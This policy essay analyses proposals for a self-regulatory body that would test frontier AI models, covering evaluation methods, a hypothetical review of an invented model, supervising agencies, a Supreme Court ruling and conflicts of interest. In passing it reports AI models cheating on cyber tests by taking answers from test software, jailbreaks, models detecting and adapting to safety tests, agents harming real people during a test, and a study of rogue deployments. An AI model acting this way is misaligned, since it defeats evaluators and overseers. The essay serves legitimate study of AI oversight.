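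Cyber tests usually have clear results, since an exploit either works or does not. Testers cannot check a biological test by making the pathogen, so they have to rely on substitutes. In October, for instance, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether coding agents could re-create published biological AI tools from limited information. The US National Laboratories would be especially useful for biological tests, because their staff can judge a model's answers against classified knowledge. Deception is probably the hardest to test, since testers must guess what a deceptive model would do and then give it an opportunity to do it.

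Hassabis's held-out tests, which developers would not see in advance, are meant to stop labs from training models to pass them. CAISI's April evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, showed how much difference such tests can make. On DeepSeek's reported benchmarks, the model was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI committed in advance to nine benchmarks of its own, two of them held-out, and found the model closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old.

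On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of fixing software bugs, DeepSeek's model solved 74 per cent of the tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 81 per cent. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, they scored 44 and 78 per cent. The larger gap on PortBench shows how much better a developer can make its model look by choosing the benchmarks. It does not prove that DeepSeek trained its model for the public test, because the model may just be bad at rewriting programs in another language.

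Held-out tests are difficult to keep secret. If testers reach a model through the developer's servers, the developer could record the questions. CAISI avoided this by running DeepSeek's published model on cloud hardware. For an unreleased American model, the Standards Body would need either its own copy, which would be a target for theft, or a binding promise from the lab not to record the tests.

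Tests also become saturated, meaning that every good model scores near the top. GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 all scored between 93 and 96 per cent on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, although their scores on CAISI's other tests were far apart. Hassabis would replace saturated tests, perhaps every quarter, but scores on a new test cannot be compared directly with scores on the old one.

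CAISI compares models using a method borrowed from the statistics of school exams. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and uses all the results to estimate an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. The model's chance of solving the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)), which is one half when ability equals difficulty. On CAISI's published scale, every extra 200 points triple the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds on a given task should be about 12 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek's model had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time. The Standards Body could replace a benchmark and keep the same scale, as long as some models had taken both the old test and the new one.

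However, a safety regulator could not rely on that overall score. CAISI weights five fields equally, including mathematics, so a model could be mediocre overall but exceptionally good at hacking.

### A 30-day review of an invented model

Nobody has published a detailed timetable for the review Hassabis describes, but recent tests suggest how such a review might work. Suppose a lab wants to release a model called Larch, which can work on its own for days and has scored high enough to count as a frontier model.

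On the first day, the lab gives the testers two versions of Larch, one with the safeguards that customers will get and one with almost none. Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that developers often give CAISI versions with reduced safeguards, because safeguards can hide what a model can do. The testers also ask for Larch's written reasoning and the results of the lab's own tests, though the lab could refuse in a voluntary system.

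The testers spend the next few days checking that they are running Larch properly, since a wrong setting can make a strong model look weak. They repeat a test whose result the lab has already reported, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's model. Then they must decide how much computing Larch may use on each task. AISI has found that raising this limit changes which tasks agents can solve and how fast frontier models appear to improve. A hostile government might spend far more on computing than the testers' budget allows.

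The main tests take about ten days. Larch attempts 100 hacking puzzles and then a complete attack on a simulated company network, which requires combining many steps. Biologists with security clearances at a national laboratory grade the help Larch gives with parts of dangerous work. Another team gives Larch tasks it cannot finish honestly and checks whether it cheats or lies.

Larch solves 62 of the hacking puzzles, and the limit is 60. When the testers read the records, they find that it solved nine of the puzzles by taking the answers from the test software. This is realistic, because AISI found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. Without those nine, Larch's score is 53, which is under the limit. But breaking into the test software is also a kind of hacking, so a cautious tester might count them. The body could write a rule for this in advance, but only for the kinds of cheating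 that somebody had thought of.

The testers next try to get past the safeguards on the version meant for customers. After four days they find a jailbreak that works on most harmful requests. The lab trains a filter to block it, and the testers fail to beat the filter in the two days left for this test. That result is less reassuring if a determined attacker would keep trying for much longer.

In the last week the reviewers have to decide whether Larch is safe to release. They know that it can take over a weakly defended simulated network, that it gives modest help with biology, and that one jailbreak worked until the lab blocked it. They do not know how many criminals would use it, whether those criminals already have something as good, or whether hospitals have repaired the flaws it can find. Two reviewers could accept every capability score and still disagree about release, because the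 scores measure the model, while judging release safe means predicting what people will do with it. For minor faults, Frazier suggests a useful compromise, a provisional certificate with a deadline for fixing them.

Thirty days is barely enough for all this. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations, according to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. Thirty calendar days include about 21 working days. The evaluator METR had GPT-5 for four weeks before its release in 2025 and spent three of them on active testing. If the lab changed Larch in the final week, nobody would have time to repeat the tests.

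### What outside testers found in 2026

AISI's testing of GPT-5.5 before its launch was close to what Hassabis proposes. AISI gave the model hacking tasks and multi-step simulated attacks. GPT-5.5 was one of the strongest models AISI had tested on cyber tasks, and the second to complete one of the simulations from start to finish. AISI also found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that worked across many kinds of harmful request. As Gadinis notes, AISI published the result but had no power to delay the launch.

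In CAISI's April comparison, GPT-5.5 solved 71 per cent of a set of 285 difficult hacking puzzles and Opus 4.6 solved 46 per cent. CAISI estimated 32 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Pro from a sample of the puzzles. The results give a clear ranking of the models, but they do not measure how much damage a criminal would do with any of them, because each puzzle has a known solution and nobody is defending it.

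Testers also disagree about how far Chinese models lag behind American ones. AISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro and another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks. CAISI put DeepSeek's model eight months behind across the five fields it tested, while DeepSeek's own data implied two months. In July, AISI and CAISI jointly found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models on cyber ability, whereas Axios had cited two evaluations that found Chinese systems level with them. These results may all be accurate, since the tests and models differed. But a regulator deciding whether to hold back an American model would want to know how soon attackers could get an equivalent elsewhere, and it might decide differently if the gap were two months rather than eight.

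METR tried to assess more than how well a model scores. From 16 February to 16 March, it had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including their unedited reasoning. The companies also gave it confidential information about how they used and monitored these models. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), its staff used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, ranging from hacking METR's own systems to working out how to imitate sunlight.

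METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents inside a company could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It considered the agents' means (what they could do), motive (whether they might try it) and opportunity (whether the company's safeguards would stop them). METR concluded that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but could not make it highly robust. The agents could finish some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, but were much weaker at strategy and stealth.

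METR's finding is more useful to a regulator than a benchmark score because it gives an upper bound on what the agents could do. METR could establish that bound because it had studied the companies' defences as well as their models. But the finding applied only to the few weeks it covered, and METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

### How long a result stays true

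Even a careful measurement can be too imprecise to support a rule. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of software task that the model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a human. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The benchmark had too few very long tasks to separate the best models. A regulator that had set a limit of 24 hours could not have told whether Opus 4.6 exceeded it.

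Adding longer tasks helps only for a while. METR did so in November, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still reported that capabilities were getting harder to measure. The scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

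Models also change after the test. AISI received a newer version of Mythos Preview after publishing its results on an earlier one. A developer can retrain a model or connect it to new tools, and users can retrain an open-weight model themselves. In October, AISI reported that excluding dangerous data from the training of open-weight protein models worked as a safeguard, but that further training might undo it.

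Sometimes a model stays the same but people find new ways past its safeguards, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5 within days of its launch.

Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it might seem. OpenAI has reported that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AISI warned in December that several properties that let people monitor AI systems were weakening.

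Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the body should certify a lab's processes and continuous monitoring rather than one model's performance on one date, and should state plainly that its early evaluations deserve only provisional confidence. In Larch's case, the certificate might require the lab to watch for misuse, repeat the tests after each substantial update, and be able to withdraw the model quickly. Drawing on its experience, METR likewise considers regular assessments of a whole company much more promising than assessments of one model at release, at least for the risk that AI systems act against their developers' wishes.

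A lab certified for excellent procedures could still release a dangerous model. Process certification also works poorly for open-weight models. Once people have downloaded copies, the developer cannot monitor their use or recall them, so nearly all the protection has to come from testing before release. For closed models, it is better to test for clear dangers before release and then monitor for what the tests missed.

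### Access and people

The companies have so far decided what METR may see and publish. In its exercise with four labs, any lab could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its confidential information. The labs could also remove such information from the report, though they had no right to approve the whole report. METR admitted that its need for good relations with the companies affected its decisions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the labs. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but a regulator could hardly work the same way.

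The terms of a review can vary even with one company. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's account of its own risks. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing. Two weeks later METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a much deeper study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This time METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts. According to the study, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers.

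Even with good access, evaluators have to use judgement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Under a binding rule, someone would have to settle that disagreement.

Nguyen and colleagues propose multi-year agreements that tie access to funding. These would fix the worst feature of METR's exercise without requiring Congress to act. But a contract cannot bind a lab that refuses to sign it, so a law would eventually be better.

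The paper also calls for evaluation to become a profession. It suggests scholarships in return for a period of service, which intelligence agencies already use to compete with private employers, and stable careers for people who stay. Conflict-of-interest rules would discourage people from taking the job merely as a step toward working at a frontier lab. Such rules could do harm at first, because many of the people who know how to test these models work at the labs or hope to. The paper would let companies lend staff to build shared testing tools, which seems sensible while the profession is small.

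AI models can run and grade many tests, but people still have to work out what is worth testing. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### Secrets, spies and escaped agents

Some results would be too dangerous to publish. If Larch had found a working attack on software that hospitals use, the full record of the test would include instructions for carrying out the attack. Nguyen and colleagues point out that no FINRA examination has ever produced information that was a national security asset. Tests based on intelligence about real attackers might also reveal what the government knows about them.

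A body with early access to every lab's models would be a prime target for spies, who could look there for the models, the held-out tests and the unrepaired flaws instead of breaking into each company separately. Evaluators already attract attackers. METR (2026) disclosed that thieves stole a key to its account for public models in March and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses.

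The body would also have to protect outsiders from its own tests. During a cyber evaluation, AISI gave agents internet access to match a real attacker's tools, and in a few runs the agents took action against real people. AISI disclosed this in August and paused its riskiest cyber tests. By the start of October it had tightened internet access and added live monitoring, and it could resume most of its work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). If a compulsory regulator paused its tests like this, it would have to either delay every frontier release or let untested models through.

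Nguyen and colleagues' three levels of disclosure are meant to limit this secrecy. For Larch, the public might see a rating such as "high cyber capability, provisional confidence". The lab would receive a confidential report on the jailbreak and the cheating so it could fix them. Only officials with security clearances would see the details of the attacks and the biological work. A small group from the intelligence agencies would help testers learn from real threats but would not write the tests.

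They want these levels set before the first secret finding, because officials tend to classify more and more when nobody has defined the limits. The government's handling of its voluntary framework suggests they are right to worry, since its secrecy covers the testing procedure as well as the results. The Office of the National Cyber Director declined to produce key documents about the framework, despite a September agreement with a non-profit that had sued for information, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

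A lab would find it hard to contest a rating based on evidence it could not see, so some of its staff would need clearances. The public would have to take more on trust. The regulator could still publish which kinds of test it ran, how long it had access to the model and how much computing power it used. It could also state when a rating depended on classified evidence, as METR does when a company has removed information important to METR's conclusions.

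## Which agency would supervise the body, and with what powers

The public could not check a rating based on secret tests, so it would have to trust the government agency that supervised the testers. Reports conflict on which agency the administration had in mind. In July, Bloomberg's sources said the regulator would report to the SEC. In September, Gadinis described the plan as a FINRA for AI that "reports to a Treasury official".

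Bloomberg's version is better supported, because it came from people familiar with the plan, while Gadinis cites no source. But Bloomberg's report, as reprinted in Claims Journal, also warned that the plan could change, and officials had two months to change it before Gadinis wrote. Gadinis may also have assumed that the Treasury would be in charge because Bessent had helped develop the plan.

### The candidates

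Thomas would have the supervisor approve the SRO's rules and budget, hear appeals from its decisions, and punish companies when the SRO does not. The supervisor would also examine the SRO, decide which companies have to join, write the rules for open-weight models, and test frontier models before release. No existing agency is good at all of these tasks.

| Supervisor | Experience with SROs | Technical skill | Security clearances | Political exposure |
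|---|---|---|---|---|
| The SEC | Decades, including its supervision of FINRA | Little in AI | Not equipped for secret cyber or biological tests | The president can probably dismiss its five commissioners |
| A Treasury official | Nothing comparable to the SEC's | Strong in finance, weak in AI | The Treasury has an intelligence office, which concentrates on finance | The president can dismiss the secretary |
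| Commerce, through an enlarged CAISI | Nothing comparable to the SEC's | The strongest of the four | CAISI already tests models for national security risks | The president can dismiss the secretary |
| A new agency | None | Depends on whom it could hire | It would have to start from nothing | The president could probably dismiss its leaders |

The SEC could easily judge whether the SRO had given a company a fair hearing, but it would struggle to judge whether a biological test was any good and might have to borrow CAISI's staff for that. Nguyen and colleagues still think that a body reporting to the SEC "could be a reasonable answer", and worry more about how the body would get money and access to models.

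The Treasury's main qualification is the clearinghouse for software flaws that Trump's June order required it to set up. Running the clearinghouse would give it useful experience with cyber risks, but none with pathogens or deceptive models. Treasury officials would probably also focus mostly on threats to banks.

CAISI has the relevant staff and already deals with the companies. According to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, most of the major developers have agreed to let CAISI test their models before release. CAISI may also have an advantage over the SEC in Congress, where the two agencies answer to different committees. As Stan points out, Ted Cruz, one of the three senators negotiating an AI bill, chairs the committee that oversees the Commerce Department and CAISI.

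Thomas would split CAISI in two. The staff who test models before release and coordinate with other agencies would form the supervisor. They would stay in the Commerce Department but leave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a standards laboratory that does not regulate anyone. NIST would keep CAISI's standards work, international work, and assessments of foreign rivals' models.

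Part of this split makes little sense. Thomas wants the supervisor to test open-weight models for his registry, and many of the best ones are Chinese, so two teams in one department would test Kimi K3. Good testers are too scarce to duplicate the work, so it would be better to move the foreign assessments to the supervisor as well.

A new agency would start without entrenched practices, but Thomas thinks it could take years to set up and would be the hardest option to get through Congress. He also rejects the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Federal Communications Commission as too political and resistant to change, and committees of several agencies as too cumbersome. He rejects the Energy Department because he says it has no regulatory culture and would treat every question as one about energy. He dismisses it a little too quickly, since it also oversees the National Laboratories,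 where scientists with clearances would do much of the biological and nuclear testing.

An enlarged CAISI still looks like the best choice because it already has testers, which Congress can't give the SEC by passing a law. Congress can write the SEC's procedures for supervising an SRO into a new statute for CAISI to follow.

### Trump v. Slaughter

Congress used to shield some regulators from the president by letting him dismiss their leaders only for misconduct or neglect. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices held that this protection was unconstitutional for the FTC, and their reasoning covers most similar agencies.

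The FTC has five commissioners with seven-year terms. By statute, the president could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 Trump dismissed the two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without accusing them of any of these. He told them their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and the lower courts sided with her because of *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 case in which the Supreme Court ruled against President Roosevelt for dismissing an FTC commissioner in much the same way.

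On 29 June 2026 the Court overruled that case. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to the president alone, so he must be able to dismiss anyone who uses it on his behalf. In 1935 the justices had avoided this conclusion by calling the FTC's work "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial". Roberts rejected those labels, reasoning that an agency uses executive power whenever it carries out Congress's instructions against private parties. The FTC does this by writing binding rules, deciding cases against companies in its own hearings, and suing them in federal court. An AI supervisor that approved binding rules and ruled on penalties would use executive power too.

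Roberts wrote that the decision should not be read to threaten the Federal Reserve, and he also set aside specialised courts such as the Tax Court. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld the protection of the Fed's governors. Justice Amy Coney Barrett thought the two rulings were "in serious tension", according to Talking Points Memo. Congress could hardly claim the Fed's exception for an AI regulator, because that exception rests on the history of the national banks Congress founded in the country's early decades.

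He noted that some bodies chartered by Congress, such as the Boy Scouts and the Society of American Florists, have no executive power. Congress may also create independent agencies to help with its own work, such as gathering information. Congress could therefore probably set up an AI testing office whose head the president could not dismiss, as long as the office only investigated and reported. If the office could also block a model, its head would have to answer to the president.

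Lawyers disagree about how far the decision reaches beyond the FTC. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) concludes that the president can now dismiss the heads of most independent regulatory agencies at will. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the Court ruled only on the FTC, but describes similar protections at dozens of agencies as now "on precarious legal footing". Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told the ABA Journal that the ruling could give Trump direct control over virtually all federal employees, although other precedents still protect them. If courts read the ruling that broadly, a president could dismiss a CAISI tester whose results he disliked.

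### What Thomas and Gadinis conclude

Gadinis writes that every federal agency except the Federal Reserve now answers to the White House, so he prefers a private board modelled on those in accounting. His claim goes slightly further than the Supreme Court did, but it is right about any agency with the power to block a model.

Thomas accepts a supervisor whom the president can dismiss, and relies on the SRO's private board for independence. Board members would serve staggered terms of more than four years, so most of them would have been chosen before a new president took office. Only the board could remove a member.

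Congress can still control how a commission votes, so Thomas is not quite right to conclude that formal independence is no longer a reason to choose one agency over another. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a supermajority, or a minimum number of members present, before a commission can act. For example, Congress could let the SEC approve an SRO rule by a simple majority but require four of its five commissioners to agree before it rewrites one. A president could dismiss the commissioners who objected, but he would not have four votes until the Senate confirmed replacements.

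This would be impossible with a single official at Commerce or the Treasury, which is a modest argument for the SEC or a new commission. The Research Service warns that such requirements could also make an agency slow or unable to act. For example, two commissioners could block an urgent rewrite of a dangerous rule.

### Asking for a rule

Thomas expects the SRO to write most of the rules, but the supervisor in his proposal could require it to start work on one. Suppose the supervisor wants a rule on when a jailbreak is serious enough to take a model off the market, which was the question behind the Fable 5 dispute. It would publish a request and take public comments, and the SRO would have to act by a deadline set in statute. The SRO's technical staff would then draft a rule, and its board would vote on it.

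The draft would then go to the supervisor, which could approve it or send it back. The supervisor could also edit it, because some courts have suggested that a private body's rules are unconstitutional if the government cannot change them. Thomas worries that a political appointee would use this power to take over the drafting. He would limit edits to the subjects the statute assigned to the SRO, require the supervisor to give reasons, and let courts settle disputes.

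If the SRO did not respond adequately by the deadline, the supervisor could impose its own rule. Thomas hopes it would rarely need to, because the companies would much rather write the rule themselves.

The supervisor would decide what counts as adequate, so if it wanted a lax rule, or one that would hurt a particular company, it could reject every draft and then issue its own fallback rule. The SRO could sue, but the rule might be in force for a year or more before a court struck it down. Congress could postpone a disputed fallback rule until a judge had at least looked at it. That would leave the industry without a rule on the subject for a few more weeks, but for most subjects the delay would do little harm.

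### Examinations, penalties and appeals

Thomas's SRO would enforce its rules mainly by examining the companies, as FINRA does. The examiners, who would be separate from the people who designed the tests, would look at how a developer chose its training data, trained the model, and monitored it after release.

If the examiners found a likely violation and the company disputed it, the two sides would first try to agree on a fix. Thomas expects formal hearings to be rare. A company that lost a hearing could appeal to the SRO's board, then to the supervisor, and then to a federal court.

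The SRO would impose the lighter penalties itself, such as extra testing for a borderline model or closer monitoring for a company that kept breaking the rules. The supervisor would concentrate on major violations, which might bring a large fine or the suspension of a model already on the market. It could act against a company without waiting for the SRO, and could penalise the SRO for failing to enforce the rules. In Thomas's April example, the SRO suspended a model itself, but under the July division of labour, an official whom the president could dismiss would usually decide on the most severe penalties.

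Thomas also thinks the companies would press the SRO to enforce its rules, because each rule burdens some of them more than others and they want their rivals examined. This is plausible for a rule that mainly burdens one lab. But if a rule were a heavy burden on every lab, they would all be better off if the SRO quietly ignored it, and only the supervisor would have a reason to object.

A more serious problem with the appeals process is how long it could take. A broker who wins an appeal after two years can go back to work, but a frontier model would be obsolete by then. Thomas does not say whether a company could keep selling a model during its appeal. A dangerous model might stay on the market for months if sales continued, but if they stopped, a mistaken suspension would destroy most of the model's value before anyone reversed it.

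The senators' draft would let a developer go straight to federal court. That could be quicker than Thomas's three appeals, but a judge would have to decide a highly technical dispute without earlier rulings by experts. A sensible compromise would be to keep Thomas's appeals and have the supervisor decide within a few days whether a suspension should continue during them. The developer would also have an immediate right to ask a court to lift the suspension.

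### How independent the private board would be

A president could not order Thomas's board to open a case against a company, and could not dismiss its members for refusing. If the White House accused a company of breaking the rules, the SRO's staff would know from having examined its models whether the accusation had any basis, and could say so without losing their jobs.

But a president could use the supervisor to block almost anything important the board tried to do. The supervisor could reject a strict rule, refuse to approve the budget, or veto new board members until several seats were empty. The minimum charge on computing providers that Thomas wants would help little if the supervisor refused to let the SRO spend the money. Congress could solve the budget problem by letting the previous year's budget continue until the supervisor approved a new one. It could not let a new rule take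 effect while awaiting approval, because the Constitution requires the government to approve a private body's rules before they bind anyone.

The board could therefore choose what to propose and investigate, but it could not make anything binding on its own. A president who opposed regulating AI could largely prevent it. Using the regulator against a particular company would be harder, because the supervisor would have to act on its own and defend its reasons in court.

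The administration's treatment of Anthropic is a hard case for Thomas's proposal, because the supervisor Thomas proposes would sit in the same department that sent the June letter, under the same secretary. Adam Thierer, a fellow at the libertarian R Street Institute, warned in *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026) against letting officials force "politically unfavored actors" to pull their models late on a Friday afternoon. The new supervisor would at least have to name a rule that Anthropic had broken, whereas the letter gave no specific reason.

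But the department could bypass the SRO by using export controls again. Gadinis's accounting-style board would be just as easy to bypass. To prevent this, Congress would have to restrict the use of export controls against models that had passed the body's tests, and Trump would probably veto that.

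## The conflict-of-interest objection

A private board could protect an AI regulator from the president and still leave it too close to the AI companies. Critics of the FINRA model expect this to happen. Their objection has three steps:

1. The AI companies would supply the regulator's money, some of its board, many of its staff and much of its technical knowledge.
2. Each of these would give the companies leverage over the regulator.
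3. The leverage would soften the regulator's standards, or its verdicts on particular models.

The result would be regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the firms it oversees instead of the public. This can happen without bribery. A tester who hopes to work at OpenAI might choose not to challenge a borderline result, and a manager might delay a strict rule until the companies have paid their fees.

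The labs could influence the regulator through money, board seats, staff and technical knowledge, and each of these conflicts needs a separate safeguard. For example, a regulator that took no money from the labs could still rely on their engineers to interpret test results.

### What the critics say

Kahn cited FINRA's record as an example of the problem. He wrote that Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, had repeatedly criticised FINRA for favouring the brokerage firms "that pay its bills" over individual investors. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, has said its fines are so low that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them than to comply.

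Warren's letters make a narrower case than Kahn's summary suggests. In August 2024, Warren (2024) asked FINRA's chief executive about a Bloomberg report that FINRA had brought only 426 enforcement actions in 2023, the fewest in its history. Fines had fallen from $173.8 million in 2016 to $88.4 million. FINRA had also issued press releases on only 10 cases in 2023, compared with 63 in 2015. A FINRA spokesperson had told Bloomberg that there were fewer bad actors left to punish. Warren saw no evidence of this and pointed out that the SEC's enforcement numbers had stayed fairly steady. She suspected a deliberate effort to deregulate and connected it with an internal overhaul FINRA had begun seven years earlier.

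Warren did not argue that the firms' fees had caused the decline. Her letter is reasonable evidence that FINRA became more lenient, but the numbers would look the same if its leaders simply believed in lighter enforcement, as the leaders of a government agency might. Some of the conflicts of interest that worry her are outside FINRA. In a 2021 letter, she objected to trading firms paying brokers to send them customers' orders (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2021).

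Another of her complaints is closer to the objection. FINRA runs the arbitration system in which customers bring claims against their brokers. Warren and Porter (2022) wrote to FINRA about a report that Wells Fargo had, with FINRA's permission, manipulated the list of arbitrators who could decide a customer's claim. If the report was true, FINRA had favoured a member firm over a customer. In reply to an earlier letter, FINRA (2022) had said that it was "fully committed to ensuring the integrity of the arbitrator selection process".

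Graham Steele applied the objection to AI at the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, Steele (2026) allows SROs a narrow role but says they cannot replace public oversight. He wants to avoid "locking in a system that benefits a few incumbent players and their investors". The FINRA-style proposals all include a government supervisor, so most could meet his condition on paper, but whether they did in practice would depend on how much the supervisor left to the companies.

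Other critics want broader representation in oversight. In *Fear Itself*, also for the Roosevelt Institute, Wilkins (2026) argues for democratic oversight that gives workers and civil society a say, and warns that companies can use safety as a "moat" against competitors. Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, also ask for rules that include civil society representation. Nader Henein, an analyst at the research firm Gartner whom Kahn quoted, said that "self-regulation is not viable". That is too sweeping a reply to Hassabis or Thomas, because neither wants the companies to regulate themselves without federal oversight.

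Government officials can have conflicts of interest too. The Center for American Progress warns that under the current system a president could hold back one company's model while approving one from a rival in which he or his family had invested. Companies also lobby agencies and Congress, often out of public view. Thomas replies to the critics that every kind of regulation is at risk of capture, and that an SRO at least allows Congress to build in defences.

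### Replacing company fees with a levy

Thomas would fund the SRO through a charge on computing providers, partly to reduce any single developer's leverage over it.

Suppose the regulator spends $200 million a year, and a lab called Northgate voluntarily pays a fifth of that. If Northgate withdraws after a harsh verdict, the regulator loses $40 million a year, enough to employ 40 engineers at Thomas's estimate of $1 million each. Northgate would not need to threaten to leave, because everyone at the regulator would know how much money it could lose.

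Suppose Congress replaces the fees with a 0.1 per cent charge on $200 billion of computing. Northgate buys $20 billion of it, so its purchases bring in $20 million. If Northgate has a dispute with the regulator, its suppliers still owe the money. Northgate could reduce the payments only by buying less computing or by buying it where the charge doesn't apply. It would have to move $5 billion of computing abroad, a quarter of its purchases, to reduce the regulator's revenue by $5 million.

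| | Voluntary fees | Levy on computing |
|---|---|---|
| Money that comes from Northgate's business | $40 million | $20 million |
| Loss if Northgate resigns | $40 million (20 per cent of the budget) | None |
| Loss if Northgate moves a quarter of its computing abroad | None | $5 million (2.5 per cent) |
| Loss if the rate falls from 0.1 to 0.08 per cent | Does not apply | $40 million (20 per cent) |

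Most of the improvement comes from making payment compulsory. If a statute required Northgate to pay $40 million under a fixed formula, it could not withhold that money either. But the levy also spreads the cost over everyone who uses American computing, including companies that run foreign or open-weight models, so the regulator would not lose a fifth of its income if Northgate went bankrupt.

The last row of the table shows that companies would instead put pressure on the SRO's budget. Thomas would let the SRO set that budget within the limits Congress put on the levy. Northgate could not cut the levy rate by itself, but every company that paid the levy would have a reason to help it try. The statutory minimum therefore has to be high enough to fund a competent regulator.

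Some of the computing providers also have a stake in frontier AI. Google and Microsoft sell computing and develop frontier models, and Amazon sells computing and has invested heavily in Anthropic. If one such company supplied 30 per cent of the computing in the example, it would pay $60 million, more than Northgate paid in fees. It could not legally refuse, but it would have a strong interest in the rate. Labs that own their data centres would not pay the charge unless Congress treated them as their own suppliers.

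The levy largely resolves the objection about money if it is set out in a well-written statute. Nobody can make a cloud company pay without one, so during the voluntary phase that Hassabis proposes, the regulator would probably depend on contributions from the labs while it wrote its first tests.

### A board that both sides approve

Thomas would give independent governors two or three more seats than industry governors. A nominating committee with an independent majority would propose each new independent governor to the full board. The candidate would need separate majorities of the industry governors and the sitting independent governors. The supervisor could veto the choice but would not have to confirm it. Since there would be no sitting governors at the start, Congress would either name the first independent governors in the statute or set up a selection committee that included civil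 society.

The independent governors could use their vote to keep out a friend of the industry, but the industry governors could also keep out anyone they feared. A researcher who had spent years exposing a lab's failures might make an excellent governor but never win their votes. Thomas wants independent governors whom the industry respects, but he also wants them to have "adversarial-oversight skills" and to resemble activist investors more than eminent academics. The industry governors might reject such candidates, since executives seldom welcome activist investors onto their boards.

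The double vote could even give industry a majority on the board. If a board had 12 independent governors and 10 from industry, and three independent governors' terms ended, the industry governors could gain a 10-to-9 majority by rejecting every replacement. Congress could prevent this by keeping each independent governor in office until a successor took over. It could also limit the industry governors to, say, two rejections for each vacancy, which would let them block an unqualified candidate but not keep rejecting candidates until they got one who favored industry.

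Electing the industry governors, instead of giving each company a seat, helps limit the influence of any single firm. Thomas would give each founding company a seat during a transition, but the statute would require elections once membership passed a certain size. Elections do not address interests that all the labs share, such as cheap tests and short reviews, or prevent companies that own parts of one another from voting together. Thomas relies on the independent governors to outvote such blocs.

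Those governors may not stay independent. Nguyen and colleagues describe concerns about "composition drift" at FINRA, in which public governors' conflicts of interest shift over time and the board loses its focus on the public's priorities. Suppose a professor joins the AI regulator's board with no ties to any lab. In her second year, her department accepts free computing from Google. In her third, a start-up she advises begins selling data to OpenAI, and she starts thinking about what she will do after her term. She might still pass FINRA's test of independence, which requires that she have no material business relationship with a member firm. Drift is a particular danger in AI because the labs do business with so many universities, hospitals and banks.

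Congress could require governors to disclose their interests every year and bar them from working for a lab or owning its shares for some years after they leave. These rules would slow the drift but would discourage some good candidates. FINRA asked the SEC in November to let it end its own public majority, so Congress should write an AI regulator's public majority into the statute, where the board and its supervisor could not remove it.

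Nguyen and colleagues would also reserve seats for public-interest organisations and protect funding for testing in areas such as privacy. They think the public would not trust a body that measured only what companies and security agencies fear. This would provide some of the democratic oversight that Wilkins wants. A governor from a civil-liberties group would also answer to a constituency outside the industry, unlike the professor.

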